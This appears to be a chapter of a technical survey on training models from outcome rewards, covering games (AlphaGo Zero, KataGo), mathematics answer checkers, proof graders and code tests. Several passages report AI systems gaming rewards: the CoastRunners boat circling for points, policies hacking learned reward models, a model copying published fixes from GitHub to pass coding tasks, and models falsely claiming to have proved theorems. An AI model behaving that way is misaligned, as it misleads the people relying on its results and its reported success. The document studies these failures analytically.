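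In practice, outcome-based training avoids the worst case because it starts from a pretrained model rather than from random choices. A model that already solves a problem a quarter of the time doesn't need an exponential search, and it produces fresh attempts as it improves. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) analysed learners that gather their own attempts and again found that polynomially many attempts are enough under a coverage condition. The paper also constructed a two-step problem in which outcome feedback needs exponentially more attempts than step feedback as the number of features in the reward grows.

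Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), reports that learning from outcomes takes about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples as learning from marked steps, where $n$ is the number of steps. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100. The argument uses a case in which several models get the same share of answers right but each is weak at a different step. The weak step can be identified from step labels but not from final answers alone. The gap disappears if models that agree in their answers must also agree in their steps. The error bounds in Guo's theorem differ only by logarithmic factors and do not give the $n/\ln n$ ratio by themselves, so the measured gap is firmer evidence. On competition mathematics, with solutions of about 14 steps, outcome labels required 4.8 times as many examples as step labels, compared with the 5.4 the formula predicts.

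Guo's gap is compatible with the earlier theorem. "At most polynomially more data" allows any gap that grows no faster than some power of $n$, and $n/\ln n$ grows more slowly than $n$. The two results also concern different tasks, since *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* is about learning a policy from scored attempts, while Guo's learner must judge whether somebody else's solution is correct.

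### From step labels back to outcomes

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) began the experimental comparison of feedback on steps with feedback on outcomes. On school mathematics problems, the two led to similar accuracy in the final answers, and outcome feedback needed less labelling. Correct reasoning also required step feedback or a learned reward model that imitated it. Lightman and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and far more step labels. Their step-trained reward model was better at picking correct solutions out of many candidates than one trained on outcomes, but they did not use either to train the model that wrote the solutions.

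Since then, much of the work has tried to derive step feedback from outcomes, because human step labels are expensive. In one common method, a model finishes a partial solution many times, and the latest step is scored by the share of completions that reach the right answer. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this takes a lot of computation and can mislead, since a model sometimes recovers from a wrong step.

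*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that a trainer can safely reward each step by how much it changes the chance of success. If the chance goes from 0.3 to 0.5, then to 0.4, and finally to 1 when the answer proves correct, the steps earn +0.2, −0.1 and +0.6. These add up to 0.7, the final result minus the starting chance. Because the intermediate values cancel, the policy that earns the highest total step reward is also the one that succeeds most often. Rewarding each step with the chance itself can favour a worse policy.

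*SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gets feedback on every token from the model itself. After an attempt, the model is given the outcome and writes a few notes on what went wrong or right. It then makes a new attempt without the notes. The same model, now given the notes, scores each token of that attempt, and training favours the tokens that the notes make more likely. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters trained this way reached 73.3% on AIME 2024 with roughly a quarter of the computation that GRPO took. Training uses thousands of scores per attempt instead of one, but they depend on the model's own diagnosis, which may be wrong.

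Fan and colleagues trained a model to reason about a solution, label each step as valid or not, and then judge whether the whole solution is correct. The reward depended only on the final verdict, but the step labels improved too. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters rose from a score of 60.3 to 85.2 after training on only 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. A model trained on the human labels collected by Lightman and colleagues scores 56.5, but it started from an older base model, so the rise from 60.3 is a fairer measure of what the training added.

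Fan and colleagues attribute the result to the close link between steps and answers in mathematics, where a model that checks the steps accurately will usually judge the answer correctly too, and so earn the reward. They expected smaller gains where that link is weaker. On tasks where an AI agent uses tools or looks things up over many turns, the same training raised average accuracy at finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points.

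## Games: the win condition as target

The rules of Go determine exactly who has won, so a program that applies them can check the result without error. Checking also takes little compute. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a simulator for an online strategy game that plays over 40 million turns per second on one graphics processor.

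Games also make it easier to train at the right difficulty. A win-or-loss result carries the most information when the system wins half the time. In *self-play*, a system plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its win rate stays near 50% as it improves. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a small language model learning simple games. Near the start of training, the model won 52% of games against the version of itself from 16 updates earlier, and near the end it won 51%. When trained instead against a fixed opponent, one of Google's Gemini models, it won no games at first and 62.5% later.

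### How AlphaGo Zero learns from a result

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, began by imitating the moves of human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) explains how it learned.

One neural network with parameters $\theta$ takes a board position $s$ and gives two outputs:

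$$(\mathbf p, v)=f_\theta(s).$$

The list $\mathbf p$ contains a probability for every move. The number $v$ is a forecast of the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows one line of play into the future. At every position along the line, it picks the move $a$ with the highest

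$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)} .$$

$Q$ is the average forecast over the positions reached through that move so far, $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of times simulations have tried it, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c=1$ and 100 simulations have passed through a position. A move with probability 0.5, 80 tries and an average forecast of 0.10 scores $0.10+0.5\times10/81$, or 0.16. A move with probability 0.1, 4 tries and an average forecast of 0.05 scores $0.05+0.1\times10/5$, or 0.25. The next simulation takes the second move, which scores higher because the program has hardly explored it. When the simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program includes that forecast in the average for every move that led there.

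The simulations concentrate on moves that turn out well, so the share of tries each move received gives a new list of probabilities, $\boldsymbol\pi$, which is usually much better than $\mathbf p$. The program chooses its move from $\boldsymbol\pi$ and continues until the game ends. The rules then give the result $z$, which is +1 for every position in which the eventual winner was to move and −1 for the others. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce

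$$(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol\pi^{\top}\log\mathbf p+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term pulls the forecast towards the actual result. If the network forecast 0.2 and the player lost, the term is $(-1-0.2)^2=1.44$. The second term pulls the move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small.

In REINFORCE and GRPO, a good result directly raises the probability of every action the policy took to reach it, whereas in AlphaGo Zero the result trains only the network's forecast of who will win. Better forecasts improve the search, and the search gives the network a separate target for every move, so a blunder can become less likely even if the player went on to win. This avoids much of the problem of assigning credit to individual steps, but it requires an environment where a program can try a move and take it back. Formal proof also allows this.

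The first training run took three days and 4.9 million games. The resulting program won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had used human data and beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was stronger within 24 hours of training. Search still improved play after training, raising the larger version of AlphaGo Zero from 3,055 to 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

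Even in Go, the designers had to define the win condition exactly. Human scoring rules are not well defined if a game stops before the boundaries between territories are settled, so AlphaGo Zero trained with Tromp–Taylor scoring, a version of the rules for computers. To save time, it also resigned games that looked lost. As a check, the designers had it play a tenth of its games to the end, and they set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations would be in games it could have won.

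### One algorithm for three games

AlphaZero applied the method to chess, shogi and Go, with a separate network for each. It added $z=0$ for draws and dropped AlphaGo Zero's use of the symmetry of the Go board. AlphaGo Zero had let a new network generate games only after it beat the current best by a clear margin, whereas AlphaZero updated a single network continually. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, each run used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to play games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Each network then played 100 games against a leading program:

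| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

Champion programs before AlphaZero relied on knowledge of one game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program could be both general and strong. AlphaZero got its target in each game only from the rules. In chess, it examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

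### A score is not a win

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, players earn points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximise the score. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. The agent didn't finish the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

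The score is a clear target because the game counts it by fixed rules. But the researchers wanted a boat that wins races, and had assumed that a boat with a high score would also win. In Go, the target matches the goal, because the designers want a program that wins under the rules.

DeepMind (2020) treats the boat as a case of *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. An added reward is safe if it equals the change in some rating of how promising the situation is. The step rewards in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* are safe because they equal the change in the chance of success. A boat rewarded in this way would gain nothing by circling, because the changes over a full lap cancel out. Points for targets that reappear, however, add up with every lap.

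The survey *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the same optimisation produces both exploits like this and superhuman play. In 2017, the poker program Libratus beat champions with oversized bets that were not then part of top-level play. A training algorithm cannot distinguish a brilliant new strategy from a loophole, because both are unusual ways to earn reward.

### When wins are too rare to learn from

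AlphaGo Zero ended every game within 722 moves and scored it, so even two random players produced a winner. In a real-time strategy game, a player typically has to destroy or capture something to win, which random play rarely achieves.

The best-known systems for such games therefore learned from more than wins and losses. OpenAI Five, which played the team battle game Dota 2 at a superhuman level, also earned frequent hand-designed rewards during the game and trained partly against its own earlier versions. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, started from agents that had learned by imitating human games (DeepMind, 2019). These agents then played in a league, where some were trained to find weaknesses in the others. AlphaStar ended up above 99.8% of ranked human players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

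Straka and colleagues tested whether a policy could learn without such help in Generals.io, where each player sees only the area around their territory and wins by capturing the opponent's general. Their agent got +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing else. The generals normally start at least 17 steps apart, too far for an untrained agent to find the opposing general by luck, so training began with them two to six steps apart and increased the distance in stages. This made early wins common without changing what counts as a win. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

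Hand-designed rewards sped up learning. In a controlled comparison, the runs that used them led by 150 Elo points after 24 hours and by 90 after 48, and were still ahead when the comparison ended. But the final agent trained on roughly ten times as many turns of play and became superhuman without hand-designed rewards. Generals.io takes much less computation to simulate than Dota 2 or StarCraft II, so this does not show that OpenAI Five or AlphaStar could have succeeded with rewards only for winning.

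### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether a program trained on a perfect target and far stronger than any human could still go wrong. They chose KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did, and trained a second program solely to beat it. KataGo stayed fixed while the attacker learned from their games, and the attacker's search used KataGo's network to predict its replies. The attacker started from random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

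The first attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by exploiting the scoring rules. It left a few stones inside KataGo's territory. Human players would usually agree that such stones were dead and remove them, but Tromp–Taylor scoring counts them, so KataGo needed to capture them before passing. KataGo passed too early, the attacker passed as well, and the game ended with the attacker ahead. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until the result was safe, and the attack won none of 1,000 games.

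Repeating the training against the repaired program produced a different attack that didn't rely on a scoring quirk. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is more than KataGo needs for superhuman play. It otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from the attacker's game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

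The rules scored KataGo's losses correctly, so KataGo had not exploited a loophole in its reward as the boat had. Self-play raises a program's average result in games against itself, and positions that never arise in those games don't affect that average. An idealised form of self-play leads in theory to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but in practice, if both copies of the program misjudge a kind of position in the same way, neither learns to steer the other into it.

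KataGo's developer began starting a small fraction of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The original attacker then won almost no games, but training it further raised its win rate to 47%. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later networks with this defence, as well as two other defences. One alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a transformer, in case the patches caused the weakness.

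| Defended program | Attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (KataGo in 2022) | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| None (KataGo in 2022) | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2023) | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023) | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023) | New type | 512 | 91% |
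| Practice on ring positions (May 2024) | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and more search usually helped the defender. Each defended program learned to beat the attacks it had practised against, but not variations that a human would handle just as easily. In the new type of attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating a position.

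Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the vulnerability, since an opponent with the same strength and habits may discourage exploration. They reached this view by elimination, after the transformer proved vulnerable too. They don't rule out a more general weakness in deep learning. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, but did not test this.

### Hidden information

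Self-play is harder when players cannot see everything. In Stratego, a board war game, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and has to guess which of the opponent's pieces is which. A bluff works only if it is rare enough, so the value of a move depends on how often the player would make it with other pieces. Because the policy plays against itself, its opponent changes whenever it shifts towards whatever currently wins, and learning can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors.

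*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepMind's DeepNash reached the level of expert humans at Stratego by self-play. The best humans remained ahead. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that overtook them. A penalty keeps its policy from becoming too predictable. The penalty and the updates both start large and shrink together during training, which damps the cycles in self-play. Training took 163 million games and a few thousand dollars, about one five-hundredth of DeepNash's computing cost.

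Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in a program that did not adapt, so the match tested more than average strength. But one person with 20 games is a far weaker attacker than the program that beat KataGo.

Ataraxos appears to have blind spots too, based on an experiment with its search. The search tests moves by assuming that both sides play like Ataraxos's network, and a penalty keeps the chosen move close to what the network alone would have played. When Sokota and colleagues removed that penalty, the rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, well below the network's 2,095 without search. The search had exploited quirks of the network that other opponents don't share.

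### Language models that play against themselves

A language model can also learn by self-play, which researchers hope will teach it reasoning that is useful elsewhere. In *SPIRAL*, one model played both sides of noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker, and a simple negotiation game, and its reward was the result of each game. Moving first is an advantage in some games, so the training subtracted a separate average reward for each game and side. Without this subtraction, under plain REINFORCE, the model soon stopped reasoning, and its replies shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none.

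The zero-sum rules of Go also prevent either player from gaming the reward, because neither can choose what counts as winning. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses a different arrangement, in which one model sets tasks and another solves them. The task-setter gets the highest reward when the solver rarely succeeds but doesn't always fail. A clever enough task-setter can hit that rate with tasks that teach the solver nothing, and progress stops.

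In *SPIRAL*, training on games that involve no mathematics problems raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 32.4% to 42.9%. Training it to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model helped less. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to habits such as working through cases one by one, which another language model found at similar rates in the games and in the mathematics solutions.

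Part of the gain may come from learning basics such as how to give a usable answer. Before training, the base model won only 17.5% of its games of noughts and crosses against a Gemini model, while random moves won 24.5%, so it was probably failing at these basics. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason, gained much less from the same self-play, going from 63.0% to 64.4% on the six benchmarks.

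## Mathematics: checking the final answer

A mathematics checker usually has only an answer key, so it marks an attempt by comparing its final answer with the key. Games don't need a key because the rules determine the score for any position the players reach. Developers have trained strong models by checking final answers, but the method has limits. Deciding whether two answers are equal is harder than it sounds, and a problem that asks for a proof has no final answer to compare.

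### From the box to the mark

Suppose a question asks for the probability that a fair die shows an even number. The key has "1/2", and an attempt ends with "0.5" in a box. As in the prime-number problem, the checker first copies the contents of the box, so an attempt without a box normally fails, even if its mathematics is good. The checker then normalizes both answers by removing differences without mathematical meaning, such as extra spaces or dollar signs, and compares them.

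If the comparison only tests whether the strings are identical, 0.5 fails. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, describes a more tolerant checker that tries up to three comparisons. Identical strings pass. Otherwise the checker converts both answers to numbers and accepts a difference of up to 0.01%, so 0.5 passes. If that comparison fails too, it uses SymPy, a computer algebra program, to test whether two expressions, such as $(x+1)^2$ and $x^2+2x+1$, are equal.

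The tolerance also causes errors. If the correct answer is 10,000, then 10,001 is within 0.01% of it. Xin found that this checker rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the correct answer was 10,000 or higher.

Problems with simple answers avoid most of this trouble. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, notes that all answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so an exact match is enough to check them. HMMT, another American competition, includes problems that call for a proof or a construction, so the 2026 test set based on it leaves those out.

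### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

The best-known experiment with this kind of checker produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to continue text. Developers usually train such a model on written examples of good answers before reinforcement learning. The DeepSeek team skipped that stage because it suspected that human solutions, which often leave out reflection and checking, would limit what the model tried.

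The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. The accuracy part depended on the boxed answer in mathematics and on test cases in programming. The format part required the model to put its reasoning between two markers before the answer. Neither part judged the reasoning. The team decided against neural reward models for these tasks, whether they scored outcomes or steps, because it had seen policies hack them during large-scale training. Retraining such models would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process.

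Each update used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 updates, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. Both figures are well above the average for human contestants.

The responses also grew much longer and increasingly included checks and alternative approaches, although the team did not reward these directly. An intermediate version interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait" and went back over the problem, which the team called an "aha moment". Some of the extra length may not reflect better reasoning. GRPO's division by length can lengthen wrong answers by itself, as the comparison with Dr. GRPO showed, and both length and accuracy jumped when the team doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens after about 8,200 updates.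 The model's reasoning also built on its pretraining text, which *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

R1-Zero was hard to read. It mixed English and Chinese within a single solution, and it did poorly at writing and general questions, which its training had not covered. The team therefore built DeepSeek-R1 from the same base model in four stages:

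- The model first imitated a few thousand examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style.
- Reinforcement learning followed, with an extra reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward slightly lowered performance, but the team kept it for the sake of readability.
- The model then imitated a larger collection, which included its own successful solutions and material unrelated to reasoning.
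- A second round of reinforcement learning combined fixed checkers for reasoning with learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. The team used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 (Chinese olympiad) | IF-Eval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred replies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
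| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0% | 58.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0% | 73.9% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1% | 77.3% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1, finished | 79.8% | 78.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The finished R1 was far better than R1-Zero at following instructions and writing replies that people like, but it scored only slightly higher on AIME and nine points lower on the Chinese olympiad. Training only on checked answers had already produced most of the mathematical ability, and the other stages mainly made the model usable.

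Competitions of this kind no longer challenge the best models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that MathArena, a platform that tests language models on mathematics, retired its competition problems because models had nearly mastered them and might have seen some in training. It replaced them with questions that come from new research papers but still have a single exact answer. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 90.4% of the October 2026 set correctly. In the August set, 25 of the 57 questions came from papers that had just resolved an open problem.

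### How often checkers reject correct answers

Xin tested the checkers by rewriting reference answers without changing their meaning, for instance by adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. A checker that rejects a rewritten answer has made a mistake, so no human needs to judge the case. The audit covered four configurations and 4,990 reference answers.

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
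|---|---|---|
| String comparison from *DeepSeekMath* | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Three-level checker with SymPy | 87.3% | Crashes on unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

The two settings of Math-Verify, a widely used library from Hugging Face, disagreed on half of the rewrites. Most of the failures have little to do with mathematics and would be easy to fix. The string comparison did best overall, but it rejected a quarter of the rewrites between fractions and decimals, which is the mistake in the die example. The three-level checker's only failures were cases where it gave no verdict.

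The ranking in the table is less reliable than it looks. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle, so the four percentages come from somewhat different sets. Without the 2,000 reference answers that Xin made up for the test, the range narrows to between 57.5% and 88.3%, and the three-level checker moves slightly ahead of the string comparison. The audit also doesn't measure how often the checkers would be wrong during training, because a model may rarely put a stray full stop in its box.

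In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled four attempts by a model at each of more than 250,000 problems and collected 226,000 answers that a common rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models then re-examined each answer, which counted as correct only if both accepted it. By this test, 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and disagreed with only one. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary words in the answer, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval where the key had an inequality.

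The 38.5% is a share of the rejections, not of all correct answers. The roughly 87,000 wrongly rejected answers are under 9% of the million or so attempts. That fits the range Gupta and Joshi report for rule-based checkers in mathematics, which on average reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. At least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are correct. On general science questions, where answers are more often in words, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers.

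Wrong rejections do the most harm on hard problems, where a group of attempts may contain only one success. Xu and colleagues found that early in a training run on difficult questions, the rule-based checker rejected every attempt in 50% of groups, while the language models did so in only 35%. In the 15% of groups where only the rule-based checker rejected everything, the successful attempts gave GRPO no training signal.

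One remedy for the mistakes of rule-based checkers is TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that re-examines only the answers the rules have rejected. It added about 6% overhead to training. Its developers tested it on 5,000 questions chosen because the rule-based checker had made mistakes on them, comparing Qwen2.5-7B trained with and without TinyV.

| Base model | Test | Rules only | Rules and TinyV |
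|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard-to-check answers | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Average of three standard tests | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hard-to-check answers | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of three standard tests | 55.3% | 56.9% |

The repair clearly helped on problems whose answers are awkward to check, but it made little difference on ordinary ones. Since the checker was known to fail on the training questions, the benefit on a typical set would probably be even smaller.

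MathArena's rule-based checker, built on SymPy, needed more and more manual correction as the problems became harder, and in August 2026 MathArena replaced it entirely with a language model. On earlier questions, the model's marks matched the known correct ones 99.65% of the time. MathArena uses the model only for testing, where there is no policy in training that could learn to exploit its mistakes.

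### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Even a checker that never misjudged an answer would reward some bad mathematics, such as the prime-number solution whose two errors cancelled. Guessing is a more systematic problem. Someone who wants the sum of the first 100 odd numbers can work out the first few totals, 1, 4, 9 and 16, notice that they are squares, and answer 10,000. The answer is correct, but they haven't shown that the pattern continues, and some patterns don't. If you mark points on a circle and join every pair, the maximum number of regions doubles with each added point, from 1 for one point to 16 for five, but six points give at most 31. Training on final answers favors guessing from small cases whenever that works more often than the policy's other methods.

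Models that do well on final-answer problems can still do badly on proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven reasoning models four attempts at each of the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for students who have done well in competitions such as AIME. Two experts with olympiad experience graded each problem's proofs out of seven points. The best model, an updated DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. The original R1, which had scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, averaged 2.0. Of the 168 solutions written by the seven weakest models, only one earned full marks.

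Petrov and colleagues did not compare training methods, and USAMO problems are harder than AIME ones, so the low scores alone do not show that the reward was at fault. The kinds of mistakes the models made are better evidence. Models often checked a claim for small numbers and then asserted it for all of them. Many put a final answer in a box even when the problem did not call for one. QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the conditions of one problem, but after some confused reasoning it boxed only 2. The models also almost always claimed to have solved the problem. A reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer does not encourage them to admit failure, because a confident wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0.

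Language models could not yet grade the proofs reliably. Two of the three that Petrov and colleagues tried gave far too many points, even with a marking scheme and a correct solution to consult. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points on average, while human experts gave them 0.9.

### Training a grader for proofs

DeepSeek next trained a better grader. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that rewarding final answers has two basic limits. It also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and it can't be applied to theorems. Models trained this way were also poor judges of proofs and often accepted ones with obvious flaws.

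The team collected 17,503 proof problems from olympiads and similar contests, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small gaps or errors got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. A language model then learned to grade. For each proof it had to list the faults and give a score $s'$, and its reward was

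$$1-|s'-s|,$$

where $s$ is the mathematicians' score. This is outcome-based training again, with the expert's mark as the answer key, and it has the same weakness. A grader could give a flawed proof the correct score of 0 and justify it with faults that did not exist. The team therefore trained a second grader to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the reward by its verdict. The average quality of the fault lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although that figure comes from the second grader, whose approval the training was designed to win.

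The model that writes the proofs trained against these graders. It had to follow each proof with an assessment of its own work, and its reward was

$$0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m .$$

Here $s$ is the grader's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the model gave itself, and $m$ is the quality of its self-assessment. When $m=1$, a perfect proof that the model rates as perfect earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model rates it as worthless and 0 if the model rates it as perfect. Unlike a reward for the final answer alone, this one rewards accurate self-assessment. It also encourages the model to look for faults and fix them before it finishes.

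As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the grader had to improve too. The team ran it many times on each new proof. If enough runs found a fault that the second grader confirmed, the proof got the lowest score from those runs. If no run found a genuine fault, it got 1. The team sent unclear cases to mathematicians or dropped them from the data. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

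The team had kept learned reward models away from R1's reasoning tasks, but it now used one for proofs because no fixed checker can mark a proof written in ordinary language. A program can check every step only if the proof is in a formal language such as Lean. The results came from a lot of computation as well as from training. For the hardest problems, the model began with 64 proofs, graded each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Human experts marked the final versions. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest where the best human got 90.

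Models have since come close to full marks on proof contests, as they had on AIME. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42 at the 2025 USAMO, but a year later OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 problems, according to Enterprise DNA. Three language models graded its proofs, which calls for some caution because such graders had been generous in 2025. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company RedNote got 42 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, the first to do so. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35 the year before. In a separate test with anonymous grading by Cline, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also got full marks. These scores show that language models can now write rigorous proofs, but not which training rewards produced that ability.

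False claims of success have become rarer in the best models. MathArena now asks models to try to prove statements that recent research has refuted. In 168 responses to the August 2026 set, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never claimed to have a proof. It identified the statement as false 77 times and said it could not prove it the other 91 times. Other strong models are less reliable. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon answered 83% of that month's final-answer questions correctly but scored 39.8% on this test, below the 66.7% that a model would score by always declining to answer.

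## Code: running the tests

A code checker runs the program on chosen inputs and looks at the results, so it avoids most of the trouble that mathematics checkers have with notation. But tests cover only some of the inputs a program could receive, so a program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs.

### From task to mark

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and there are three hidden tests:

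| Input | Expected result |
|---|---|
| [3] | 3 |
| [1, 2, 9] | 2 |
| [4, 4, 5, 8, 9] | 5 |

A model submits this:

```python
def median(xs):
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

The function returns the middle element, which is the median only if the list is sorted. All three test lists happen to be sorted, so the program passes. Given [9, 1, 2], it would return 1 instead of 2. Unlike the Fibonacci program's lookup table, this is an ordinary mistake, but training would still reinforce it.

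Tests can also reject good programs. Suppose a fourth test expects 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4]. A program that returns 2, the lower of the two middle values, would fail, even though a function in Python's standard library does the same. If the task didn't say which convention to use, the test is at fault.

The procedure is the same for a two-line function and for a change to a large project. The model gets a description of the task and works in a *container*, an isolated copy of an operating system with the necessary software. It submits either a whole program or a *patch*, a list of lines to add and remove. The checker then runs the hidden tests, and the attempt usually has to pass all of them to succeed.

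Some designers give partial credit instead, as *CodeRL* did with its four levels of reward. Partial credit gives the model something to learn from when no attempt passes every test, but it can reward useless programs. If the task is to decide whether a number is prime, a program that always answers "no" is right for 75 of the numbers from 1 to 100.

The container must not give the model access to the solution. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes repairs to a set of 731 tasks from real software projects. Before the repairs, a leading model had copied published solutions from GitHub, the website that hosts the projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those. The container now connects only to the model, and the project's history no longer includes the fix.

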